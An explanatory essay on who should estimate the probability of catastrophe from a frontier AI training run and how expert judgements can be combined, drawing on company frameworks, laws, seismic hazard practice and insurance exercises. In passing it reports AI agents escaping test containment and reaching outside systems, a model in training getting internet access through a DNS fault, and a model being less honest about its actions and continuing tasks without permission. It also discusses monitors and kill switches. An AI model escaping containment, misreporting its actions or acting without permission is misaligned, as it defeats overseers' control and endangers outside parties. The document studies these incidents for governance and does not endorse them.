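# Who Should Estimate the Risk of a Frontier AI Training Run, and How Forecasters Combine Expert Judgements into One Probability

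## What the final risk estimate is, and who judges the risk today

A frontier training run trains an AI model to match or exceed the capability of the strongest existing models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies carry out such runs, each of which uses a lot of specialised computing hardware for weeks or months. The strongest models can now find unknown security flaws in software and work for hours without supervision, so a run could contribute to a catastrophe. Somebody has to judge how likely that is before the company starts the run, continues it or releases the result. At present the companies mostly make this judgement themselves, and they express it in words and graded levels. Under one proposal, independent forecasters would instead hear from technical experts and evaluators, and then give a regulator a single probability. The final estimate is the probability of a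 defined catastrophe that goes to the person or body with the power to decide.

### What happens in a training run

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first phase of training, software adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting text. In the next phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Many of these tasks are now long jobs in which the model writes programs, runs them and uses other software tools. The model therefore acts on real computers repeatedly during training, before its developer knows how the finished model will behave.

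Somebody can judge the risk at four points. Before training, there is no new model to test, so the evidence is the previous model's results, forecasts of what further training will add, and a description of the precautions. During training, engineers can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. The third point is before internal use, when the company's employees start to work with the model and it gains access to their code and systems. The fourth is before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, found that company policies typically provide for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, similarly divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from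 one stage to the next.

An AI system can endanger the public before it is released. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got round the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, which summarises OpenAI's own investigation, the agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

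Those agents were being tested, not trained. Two months later, on September 20, a model in training did something similar on a smaller scale. It used a faulty setting in the DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, to get limited internet access, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI had already written in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By then it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it was holding back its largest planned run while it tested smaller ones.

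During the research phase, developers cannot yet count on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as they intend and accepts human oversight. OpenAI therefore relies more on containment and monitoring at this stage than it does later, but the model may get better at breaking containment as the run proceeds. Someone can also steal the weights once they exist, even if the company never releases the model.

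### Run A

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished pretraining a model and wants to put it through the largest reinforcement learning run the developer has attempted. For four months, the model would write and execute code in a computing cluster cut off from the internet. The developer's previous model could find unknown flaws in moderately protected software, though only with an expert guiding it. The developer expects the new model to do better but doesn't know by how much.

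In Run A, the developer has written up its precautions and asked a national regulator for permission to start. The regulator may allow the run, refuse it or attach conditions, and it must decide before any checkpoint of the new model exists.

### Probabilities, thresholds and safety cases

Nobody can repeat Run A a thousand times and count the disasters, so any estimate of its risk is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes, on the available evidence, that a disaster will happen. For example, someone who puts the chance of an event at 2% should regard £2 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens.

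Subjective probabilities still have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5% to a catastrophe through a cyberattack during or after Run A, 0.3% to one through an engineered pathogen and 0.2% to one in which people lose control of the model. If these are the only routes and are roughly independent, the forecaster must put the total at 1 − (0.995 × 0.997 × 0.998), or about 1%. Companies tend to assess each danger separately, so they can find every one tolerable without anybody working out the total.

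Forecasters can also be checked for calibration, which is agreement between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of 200 events is well calibrated at that level if about 20 of them happen. This check is much weaker when the probabilities are small. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to a catastrophe in each of 100 independent runs, another gives 0.1%, and no catastrophe occurs. The chance of that outcome is about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100) if the first forecaster is right and about 90% if the second is. The record therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about two and a half, although their risk estimates differ tenfold.

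A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, above which an action is barred or goes to review. The regulator in the example might refuse any training run with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people (both figures are invented). The regulator needs a final risk estimate to apply this rule.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of measured model ability at which stated safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe harm, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in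 *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A model at Critical also needs safeguards against the associated risks during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Capability appeals to companies largely because it is easier to measure than risk, but the same capability can carry different risks. A model at the Critical level is far more dangerous if anybody can download its weights than if it stays inside a sealed cluster, yet its test results are the same in both cases. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from a model's capability, somebody has to judge who will have access, what they will want, how well the safeguards will hold and how the rest of the world will respond.

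A safety case is one way to set out that reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model, which includes training it, as well as deploying it. For Run A, the main claim might be that the model cannot cause serious harm outside the cluster while the run lasts. Narrower claims would support it: that the cluster has no working route to the internet, that skilled attackers have tried to find one and failed, and that a monitoring system would stop the job in time if the attackers had missed a route. Each of these narrower claims needs its own test results and an account of what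 remains doubtful.

A safety case lets a critic challenge one supporting claim and see how much of the argument depends on it. But a safety case need not contain a number. Its conclusion is that the risk is acceptable, and two careful readers of the same document could come away with probabilities of 0.3% and 4%.

### Evidence, estimate and decision

Judging a run involves three separate jobs. The first is to supply evidence, for example by testing models, attacking the containment or working out how a terrorist might use the system. The second is to weigh all the evidence, including the parts that conflict, and estimate a probability. The third is to decide whether to accept that probability, given the benefits of the run and what competitors are likely to do.

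Hurricane response already divides the work this way. Aircraft crews collect measurements, meteorologists use them to estimate the chance of landfall, and a governor decides whether to order an evacuation. One governor may order it at a 20% chance and another may wait for 60%, but their choices don't affect whether the forecast is correct.

When the same people do all three jobs for an AI model, an outsider cannot tell why they approved it. They may have thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny, or that it was considerable but worth accepting. A manager who wants the run to go ahead can lower the estimate to avoid having to defend the decision. Separating the jobs also has a drawback, since the people who know the model best usually work for the company that built it. The current arrangements show how far the jobs have merged.

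### How OpenAI judges its own models

OpenAI has published the most detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, every model it covers goes through automated tests before deployment, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If these tests leave doubt, the company can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk.

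Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decision.

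Under this framework, the evidence has its own documents and the decision has its own owner, but the risk estimate has neither. The estimate is part of the Safety Advisory Group's finding on whether the safeguards are sufficient. That finding is already partly a decision, because what counts as sufficient depends on how much risk the group thinks tolerable. The framework also describes judging whether a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, so a test score alone does not settle it.

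The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This reasoning is about marginal risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if the company goes ahead minus the probability if it does not. That difference is hard to calculate or check when neither probability has been given a number.

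OpenAI's most cautious practice also depends on a probability judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. For example, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability and imposed additional monitoring, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model met the threshold. The practice seems sensible, but ruling something out means judging that its probability is below some level, and OpenAI has not stated that level.

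In the same episode, OpenAI itself judged whether its security requirements were strict enough for work to continue. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI let some Astra training and evaluation continue under its strictest security requirements, and kept a significant number of other jobs paused until they met the same requirements.

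The people who do this work have also changed. Obsolete reported in spring 2025 (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that OpenAI had moved all governance of these risks under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates in one-year terms. Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, August 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

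Safety reviews at OpenAI have recently moved back towards training. The company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on September 28, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult while each new level of capability adds complexity.

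The accompanying guidelines cover containment, monitoring, alignment tests, ways to pause a run or return to an earlier version, recorded dissent, and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. Approval comes from senior leaders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the guidelines name the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. He would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run does not rest with one layer of management. He also doubts that carrying out the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that such documents list known dangers. A final estimate would also have to account for unknown ones.

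By November OpenAI had extended the requirement to daily work. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A central system called Control Room checks each job's authorisation and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. CIOL notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results for the system and no figures on how often it has used it. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program decides that something is wrong.

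A company can decide not to release a model without estimating the probability of catastrophe. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more inclined to continue a task without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI could base its decision on this comparison with a model already in use. The developer of Run A can't make such a comparison, because the model doesn't exist yet and is expected to go beyond anything the developer has tested.

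Outsiders have begun to supply evidence for judging the risk. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI systems, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work there for four months and examine four claims, including that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers and that monitors could detect reasoning about subversion. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

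Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo's job is to test claims in the safety argument. According to the published description, that job does not include estimating the probability of catastrophe, and Apollo has no vote on whether a run continues.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

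Anthropic also both estimates the risk and acts on the estimate. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect on February 24, 2026, centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risk from its models. The new version weakened the link between estimate and action. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

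In 2025, Anthropic's procedure was to refer high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary management that appoints some of its directors. Google DeepMind's internal safety councils were responsible for approving a response when a model reached an alert threshold. Some of these bodies are more removed than others from the people who run the training, but all are part of the governance of the company that wants to build the model.

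### What laws and voluntary accords require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the model for much of the American legislation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that under the Act, developers design and carry out their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

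The law takes this light approach because of what the report calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed, so the law is meant first to produce more evidence about the risks. New York has followed with a similar framework in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has done so in SB 315.

In the European Union, a Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, responds to both the Code and the Californian law, so it gives a fair idea of what compliance looks like. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It is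 still developing an approach to a fourth risk, harmful manipulation of people.

In the document, OpenAI expresses the risk in tiers and gives no probabilities. Most of the tiers describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI reviews the tiers with "appropriate safety margins", whose size it does not give, and then accepts or rejects the remaining risk. For each model, it records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable developments would undermine that conclusion.

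The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a lower threshold for disaster than OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A probability of "catastrophe" from OpenAI would mean little unless the company said which definition it was using.

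As OpenAI interprets them, these obligations apply only marginally to training itself. The company may assess risk at any time, including during a model's development. But the processes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models that it has deployed externally, and to some internal uses where a model might circumvent oversight. The commitment to document safety before continuing a reinforcement learning run comes from OpenAI's own September guidelines.

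The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that it is not enforceable in court. OpenAI says its agreements with the four outside assessors are a way to keep its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

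None of these five instruments appears to require a company to state a numerical probability of catastrophe. The best evidence for California and the European Union is that OpenAI wrote a public document to satisfy both, presumably with legal advice, and included no such number. The inference is weaker for New York and Illinois because it rests on their laws' resemblance to California's. The reported terms of the accord concern controls and audits. A company could still calculate a probability in private. OpenAI may do so, since it says it estimates the probability of harm, but the public has not seen a figure.

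Under these arrangements, the developer of Run A would not need a regulator's permission. It would write its own safety case, and its own executives would approve it. It might let in outside assessors on terms it had negotiated, and the reports it owed to governments would mostly concern the finished model. Run A differs from current practice because a regulator has to approve the run before it starts and wants a numerical estimate of the risk.

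## Choosing who makes the final estimate

The regulator in the Run A example wants one probability of catastrophe before training starts. It could ask the developer, a panel of domain experts (specialists in AI, biosecurity, cybersecurity or another relevant field), its own staff, independent forecasters, insurers, or the traders in a prediction market. Whoever makes the estimate needs access to the developer's information and enough knowledge to understand it. They also need skill in turning evidence into probabilities, independence from anyone who gains from the answer, and some accountability to the public, who would suffer the harm.

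No candidate does well on all five criteria. The ratings below are rough, and they assume that the regulator can make the developer share its test results.

| Candidate | Access to information | Knowledge of the subject | Skill with probabilities | Independence | Accountability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | Rarely measured | Low | Low |
| Domain experts | What the developer shares | High, each in one field | Rarely measured | Mixed, since many have industry ties | Low |
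| Regulator's staff | As much as the law compels | Moderate | Rarely measured | Free of the developer, exposed to politicians | High |
| Independent forecasters | What others tell them | Low to moderate | High on short-term questions | High | Low |
| Insurers | What the applicant discloses | Low on frontier AI | High where past claims exist | Fairly high, with their own money at risk | Low |
| Prediction market | Mostly public information | Varies by trader | Poor for very unlikely events | Fairly high, but open to manipulation | None |

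### Where each candidate falls short

The developer's engineers know more about the run than any outsider will, including how the computing cluster is wired, which alarms went off last month and which doubts never reached a written report. But the developer wants the run to go ahead, so its estimate can be biased even if everyone involved is honest. People who think frontier training is too dangerous mostly don't take jobs doing it, so a poll of the staff will underrepresent their view.

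Domain experts can judge claims that a generalist can't. A virologist can tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and a security specialist can tell whether an attack on the cluster was a serious test of its security. But each expert covers only part of the question, because the catastrophe in Run A could come through a cyberattack, a pathogen or a loss of control, and nobody is a leading expert on all three. Few of these specialists regularly write down probabilities and later find out how accurate they were. Much of the relevant expertise is also inside the AI companies, so many of the best-informed people have worked for a developer, taken its money or might want to join it.

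The regulator's own staff have the strongest claim to act for the public. Legislators can question them, courts can review their decisions, and the law can give them power to demand documents. But the regulator would struggle to match the companies' salaries, and a minister who wants the country to lead in AI might press its staff for a low estimate. The staff also have a reason to overestimate the risk, since the public will blame a regulator more for a disaster it allowed than for a useful model it delayed.

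Insurers have long experience of pricing large, rare losses. Gabriel Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that mandatory liability insurance would put insurers' own capital behind their risk assessments, whereas an auditor chosen by the developer has a conflict of interest. But the insurers' incentive to assess risk accurately is weaker for the largest accidents, where the regulator needs it most. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $2 trillion one, so it has little commercial reason to find out which is more likely.

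In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, £1 if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Traders can bring knowledge that no panel would have thought to seek. But markets work badly for tiny probabilities. Suppose the contract on a catastrophe from Run A trades at 0.1p, implying a 0.1% chance, and a trader thinks the true chance is half that. Selling the contract ties up almost £1 for an expected profit of 0.05p, and a savings account would earn more than that within a week. The price can therefore stay too high. It can also stay too low, because traders have little reason to buy a contract if the payout may be worthless after the catastrophe. The regulator also can't ask for the reasons behind the price, because no single person set it.

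### The case for and against forecasters

Independent forecasters estimate probabilities, for a living or as a serious pursuit, on whatever subject a client brings them. The best known are superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

The main reason to have forecasters make the final estimate is that no formula can combine the different kinds of evidence on Run A. The file might contain the previous model's scores on hacking tests, a report from a team that attacked the cluster, an argument about which behaviour reinforcement learning rewards, and an account of OpenAI's agents getting out of their test environment in July 2026. Forecasters practise weighing such different kinds of evidence against each other. They typically start from how often something similar has happened and adjust for what is different this time.

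Suppose, with invented figures, a model got unauthorised network access in 2 of 40 comparable runs, or 5%. Better containment might bring that down to 3% for Run A. If 1 such escape in 50 would lead to a catastrophe, the risk through this route is 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.06%. A containment engineer is the right person to ask about the 3%, but has no special knowledge of the 1 in 50, which depends on what the model would do after escaping, how quickly defenders would respond and how far they could limit the damage. Forecasters are used to questions that cross fields like this.

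Forecasters also have track records, so the regulator can choose people by past accuracy instead of job title. Most of those records cover questions that resolved within a year or two, so they are limited evidence of skill at forecasting rare catastrophes. A forecaster who is paid the same fee whatever the answer also has no stake in the run.

The first argument against having forecasters make the final estimate is that they may lack the technical knowledge to question the evidence. If the developer reports that its monitoring program caught 99% of simulated escape attempts, a security specialist will ask who designed the attempts and whether the model had learned what the monitor looks for. A forecaster who doesn't think of those questions may accept the 99% and base a careful calculation on a meaningless number.

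Forecasters also depend on what other people tell them. If the developer selects the test results that go into the file, the forecasters' independence helps little. Several domain experts would not help much either if they had all learned about the run from the same company briefing.

The forecasters' lack of a democratic mandate matters because their estimate can determine whether a run goes ahead, even though the regulator formally makes that decision. If the rule bars any run with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the forecasters report 0.12%, they have in practice stopped the run. Governors also act on forecasts from unelected meteorologists, but the public can check a weather forecast the next day and has done so for generations. Forecasters of AI catastrophe would have to earn their authority in some other way, for instance by publishing their reasoning and submitting it to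 outside review.

Forecasters' lack of technical knowledge looks like the most serious of these objections, and also the easiest to reduce, because forecasters can work alongside technical experts. US nuclear regulators faced a similar problem with earthquakes and developed a procedure for it.

### The integrator in earthquake risk

To decide how much shaking a nuclear plant must withstand, analysts estimate the yearly probability that the ground at the site will shake harder than a given amount. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that experts can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, each carried out a major study of the region. For most sites, their mean estimates of the hazard differed significantly, but their medians were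 much closer.

The way a study combines differing estimates can produce such a gap. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800, which is about 20 times higher. The fifth expert's estimate accounts for almost all of that average.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the industry institute set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that studies disagreed mainly because of their procedures and much less because of their geology. The three sponsors added that a good scientist does not necessarily have the skills of a good integrator and evaluator, which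 supports the case for dedicated estimators.

The committee's remedy was to give people distinct roles. A resource expert knows a particular set of data. A proponent argues for a hypothesis. An evaluator weighs the competing hypotheses, including any of their own. In Run A, the engineer who built the cluster would be a resource expert, and a researcher who believes that long reinforcement learning runs teach models to evade oversight would be a proponent. Both should take part in the discussion, but neither should make the final estimate while acting in that role.

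A named integrator, whom Budnitz and colleagues compared to a pollster, makes the final estimate. The integrator has to represent the spread of views across the whole informed scientific community, and his or her personal opinion is only one of them. Some members of that community may not have seen the same data or taken part in the same discussions, so the integrator must work out what the community would think if they all had.

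The integrator must also take intellectual responsibility for the result and for how the study reached it. An analyst who only collects and averages other people's numbers does not meet this standard. A prediction market doesn't meet it either, and a survey of AI researchers would meet it only if somebody was prepared to defend the result.

The level of effort depends on how difficult and contentious the issue is. At Level 1 the integrator reads the literature and talks informally to a few researchers. At Level 2 the integrator questions the proponents and other experts directly, and at Level 3 brings them together to debate in workshops. At Level 4 a panel of evaluators, rather than the integrator, weighs the evidence. Each panel member gives a personal assessment, then an assessment of what the informed community as a whole would think. The integrator, who now also runs the discussions,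 combines the results but is not supposed to act as a "super-expert" who overrules the panel.

If the discussions have gone well, the integrator normally gives all panel members equal weight, but can depart from this when equal weights would misrepresent the community. The sponsors welcomed this power because a single outlier could otherwise drive the final answer, as in the example of the five experts. The same power is riskier for AI, because only one or two people may see a new kind of failure at first, and an integrator who faithfully represents the community would give them little weight.

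A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the committee's work and was impressed by the Level 4 method. But it wasn't sure that experts can assess the views of a whole community on every relevant issue. It also found the full procedure so costly that only major critical facilities were likely to use it. The panel suggested that combining opinions by judgement may be at least as valid as using formulas.

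The goal has since changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* requires estimators to capture the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". They must consider everything the wider community has proposed, then exclude what they judge indefensible. The guidelines rule out giving a discredited idea a small weight just to appear inclusive. They also warn against too narrow a range, since experts tend to understate their uncertainty and published models may not cover all the possibilities.

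The change matters for Run A. Suppose 60% of informed experts think the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and 40% think it is 5%. An integrator acting purely as a pollster would report both views, which average about 2.1%. A forecaster who had examined the second group's argument and found a flaw in it might report 0.5%. The regulator would get the first answer under the 1997 approach, but might get something closer to the second under the 2018 approach, provided the estimators could show that the flaw was real. The 2018 approach seems better suited to AI, because it is hard to say who belongs to the informed community and AI companies employ so many of its members.

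The revised procedure also limits the sponsor's influence over the study. The sponsor is usually the company that wants the licence. It pays for the work, appoints the project manager and may help find the chair of the review panel. After that, it may only change the schedule or the list of required products and answer questions. An independent panel follows the study from beginning to end. Its members serve as individuals, rather than as representatives of their employers, and judge whether the estimators have justified their conclusions, whether or not the panel agrees with them. The regulator's staff can observe the workshops and comment at the end of each day. They later accept the finished study, accept it with exceptions or reject it.

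If a sponsor has already chosen a reactor design that can tolerate only a certain amount of shaking, the people estimating the earthquake hazard may drift towards a figure that fits the design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore wants them kept unaware of the numerical results midway through the study. Similarly, a team working on Run A could estimate the probability of each route to catastrophe without seeing how close the running total was to the regulator's limit.

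None of this proves that the resulting estimates are accurate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that no quantitative test can show whether a team has captured the proper range, so it relies on the quality of the process and the review panel's endorsement. That is less reassuring for AI, where the process would be new and analysts have no basic model of how a training run leads to a catastrophe, comparable to the one earthquake analysts share of how faults produce shaking.

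### CERN's physicists

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, organised its own risk reviews. Before it started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole or another exotic object that could destroy the Earth, so CERN asked physicists to examine the danger. Their 2008 review relied heavily on the fact that cosmic rays have been producing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, and the Earth and other astronomical bodies are still here. The physicists found no cause for concern, and a group of outside scientists who advise CERN endorsed the conclusion.

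Four of the five people who wrote the review worked at CERN. Critics, including the legal scholar Eric Johnson, complained that the reviewers were too close to the project because their careers and their colleagues' work depended on it. Even physicists outside CERN belonged to a field that had waited years for the machine.

Nothing suggests that this closeness led the physicists to a wrong answer. It also did less harm than it might have, because any competent physicist could check the argument from cosmic rays without CERN's permission. The developer of Run A has no comparable argument. Its case would depend on its own tests of its own cluster, and on a model that has no natural equivalent with a record going back billions of years. The estimator's independence matters more in a case like this, where outsiders can check less.

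### Separating the storytellers from the pricers

Earthquake analysts and CERN's physicists knew roughly which disasters they were assessing, but someone estimating the risk of frontier AI may not be able to list the possible disasters, let alone assign them probabilities. This is the central problem of *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has thought of. Estimates from past experience cover only the first group, which contains almost no AI catastrophes.

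Their solution is to have one team write detailed stories of catastrophe and a separate community of underwriters estimate the risk of each one. The writers' organisation, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government agency, sends the underwriters a story. They estimate the probability that it will happen within a given period and the losses if it does, taking account of any real events in the meantime. The organisation combines their answers into an updated estimate of the risk and publishes it with the story. It then repeats the process with another story, so each round moves some disasters from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

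The stories have to be specific. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials of it in a laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars during a winter rush hour. 5,000 people ride in those cars before the authorities shut the system down. Carpenter and colleagues contrast this level of detail with the questions on most prediction markets, which are as vague as whether there will be a terrorist attack in Paris before a certain date. They also want stories to show which earlier action, by a person or a machine, would have prevented the disaster. A regulator could use that information to choose conditions for a run.

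In the simplest version of their mathematics, total losses up to time *t* are the sum of the losses from each catastrophe that has occurred:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time *t*, and each Z is the size of one loss. If catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). To take made-up figures, if the rate is 1 in 2,000 per year and the average loss is $40 billion, the expected loss is $20 million a year and the chance of a catastrophe within five years is about 0.25%. An insurer needs both the rate and the size of the losses to set a premium, but whoever makes the final estimate for Run A needs only the rate, once the regulator has defined how bad an event must be to count.

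Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the writers and the underwriters should stay independent of each other. Earthquake analysts have a practical reason to agree, because people overestimate the likelihood of an event when someone has told a good story about it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists this effect, vividness, among the common sources of bias. The person who invented the subway attack scenario is therefore probably the wrong person to estimate its likelihood.

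The method still doesn't give the regulator a total risk. Suppose the writers produce 30 stories that don't overlap, and the underwriters give each one a 0.002% chance. The total is 0.06%, which is below a limit of 0.1%. But if the writers worked for another month and produced 30 more, the total might rise to 0.12% even though the run was no more dangerous. Someone still has to add an allowance for the stories nobody has written. Overlapping stories, on the other hand, make the total too high. For example, adding the chance of a nerve gas attack in New York to the chance of "a chemical attack on any American city" counts the New York attack twice.

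### Carpenter's insurance exercise

The model for this scheme is an American terrorism insurance programme in which the federal government sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack. In one case, a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and a light wind carries the material about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims.

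*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, August 24, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The proposal is attractive because the government already has the authority to collect such estimates on terrorism, and insurers are used to providing them.

However, insurers in the Atlanta exercise mainly estimate losses, not the probability of the attack. A close copy for AI would show the regulator how bad a particular disaster might be, but not how likely it was. It would also measure harm in insurance claims. In Atlanta, insurers could assume that their workers' compensation losses consisted only of medical expenses. A regulator whose limit refers to 10,000 deaths would have to convert claims into deaths, and the claims might not include uninsured victims. So the exercise could help to define and rank catastrophes before forecasters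 start work, but it would not produce the final estimate on its own.

### A vote without a probability

The regulator could also decide without a numerical risk estimate. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has proposed two thresholds for the total computation that goes into a model, including any earlier models it builds on. Above the lower threshold, government or international inspectors with no past or present conflict of interest with the developer would have to oversee the run. They could pause it at any time if they saw evidence of danger, and a fixed share of its computing power would go to safety tests. Above the higher threshold, a run would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an international expert board found the case for the safety mechanisms convincing and the representatives of every participating party agreed to an exception.

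One advantage of this arrangement is that board members don't have to pretend they can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.2% risk. The political representatives also supply the mandate that forecasters lack, and a developer has to persuade sceptics rather than rely on a favourable average.

But a vote doesn't record how worried people are. Suppose nine members vote on Run A, the limit is 0.1%, and approval needs two-thirds. Six members privately put the risk at 0.09% and vote yes. Three put it at 2% and vote no. The run goes ahead, even though the average of the nine estimates is about 0.73%, roughly seven times the limit. A vote can also mislead when it refuses a run. If all nine put the risk at 0.11%, they refuse unanimously, although each considers the run a borderline case.

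Members may also apply different limits on acceptable risk. One might vote yes because they think the risk is tiny, and another because they think a rival country will otherwise train the model first. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether members disagreed about facts or values, which was also the problem with leaving the whole judgement to the developer. Having each member write down a probability before the debate and another before the vote would be an easy improvement.

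### Workable divisions of labour

The simplest arrangement for Run A would have a small group of forecasters make the estimate. The developer's engineers and outside evaluators would supply evidence, domain experts would answer questions, and the regulator would decide. This would be quick, perhaps taking weeks, and would keep the estimate separate from the decision. But the estimate would lack technical depth, and the group might never notice if the developer left a test with unfavourable results out of the file.

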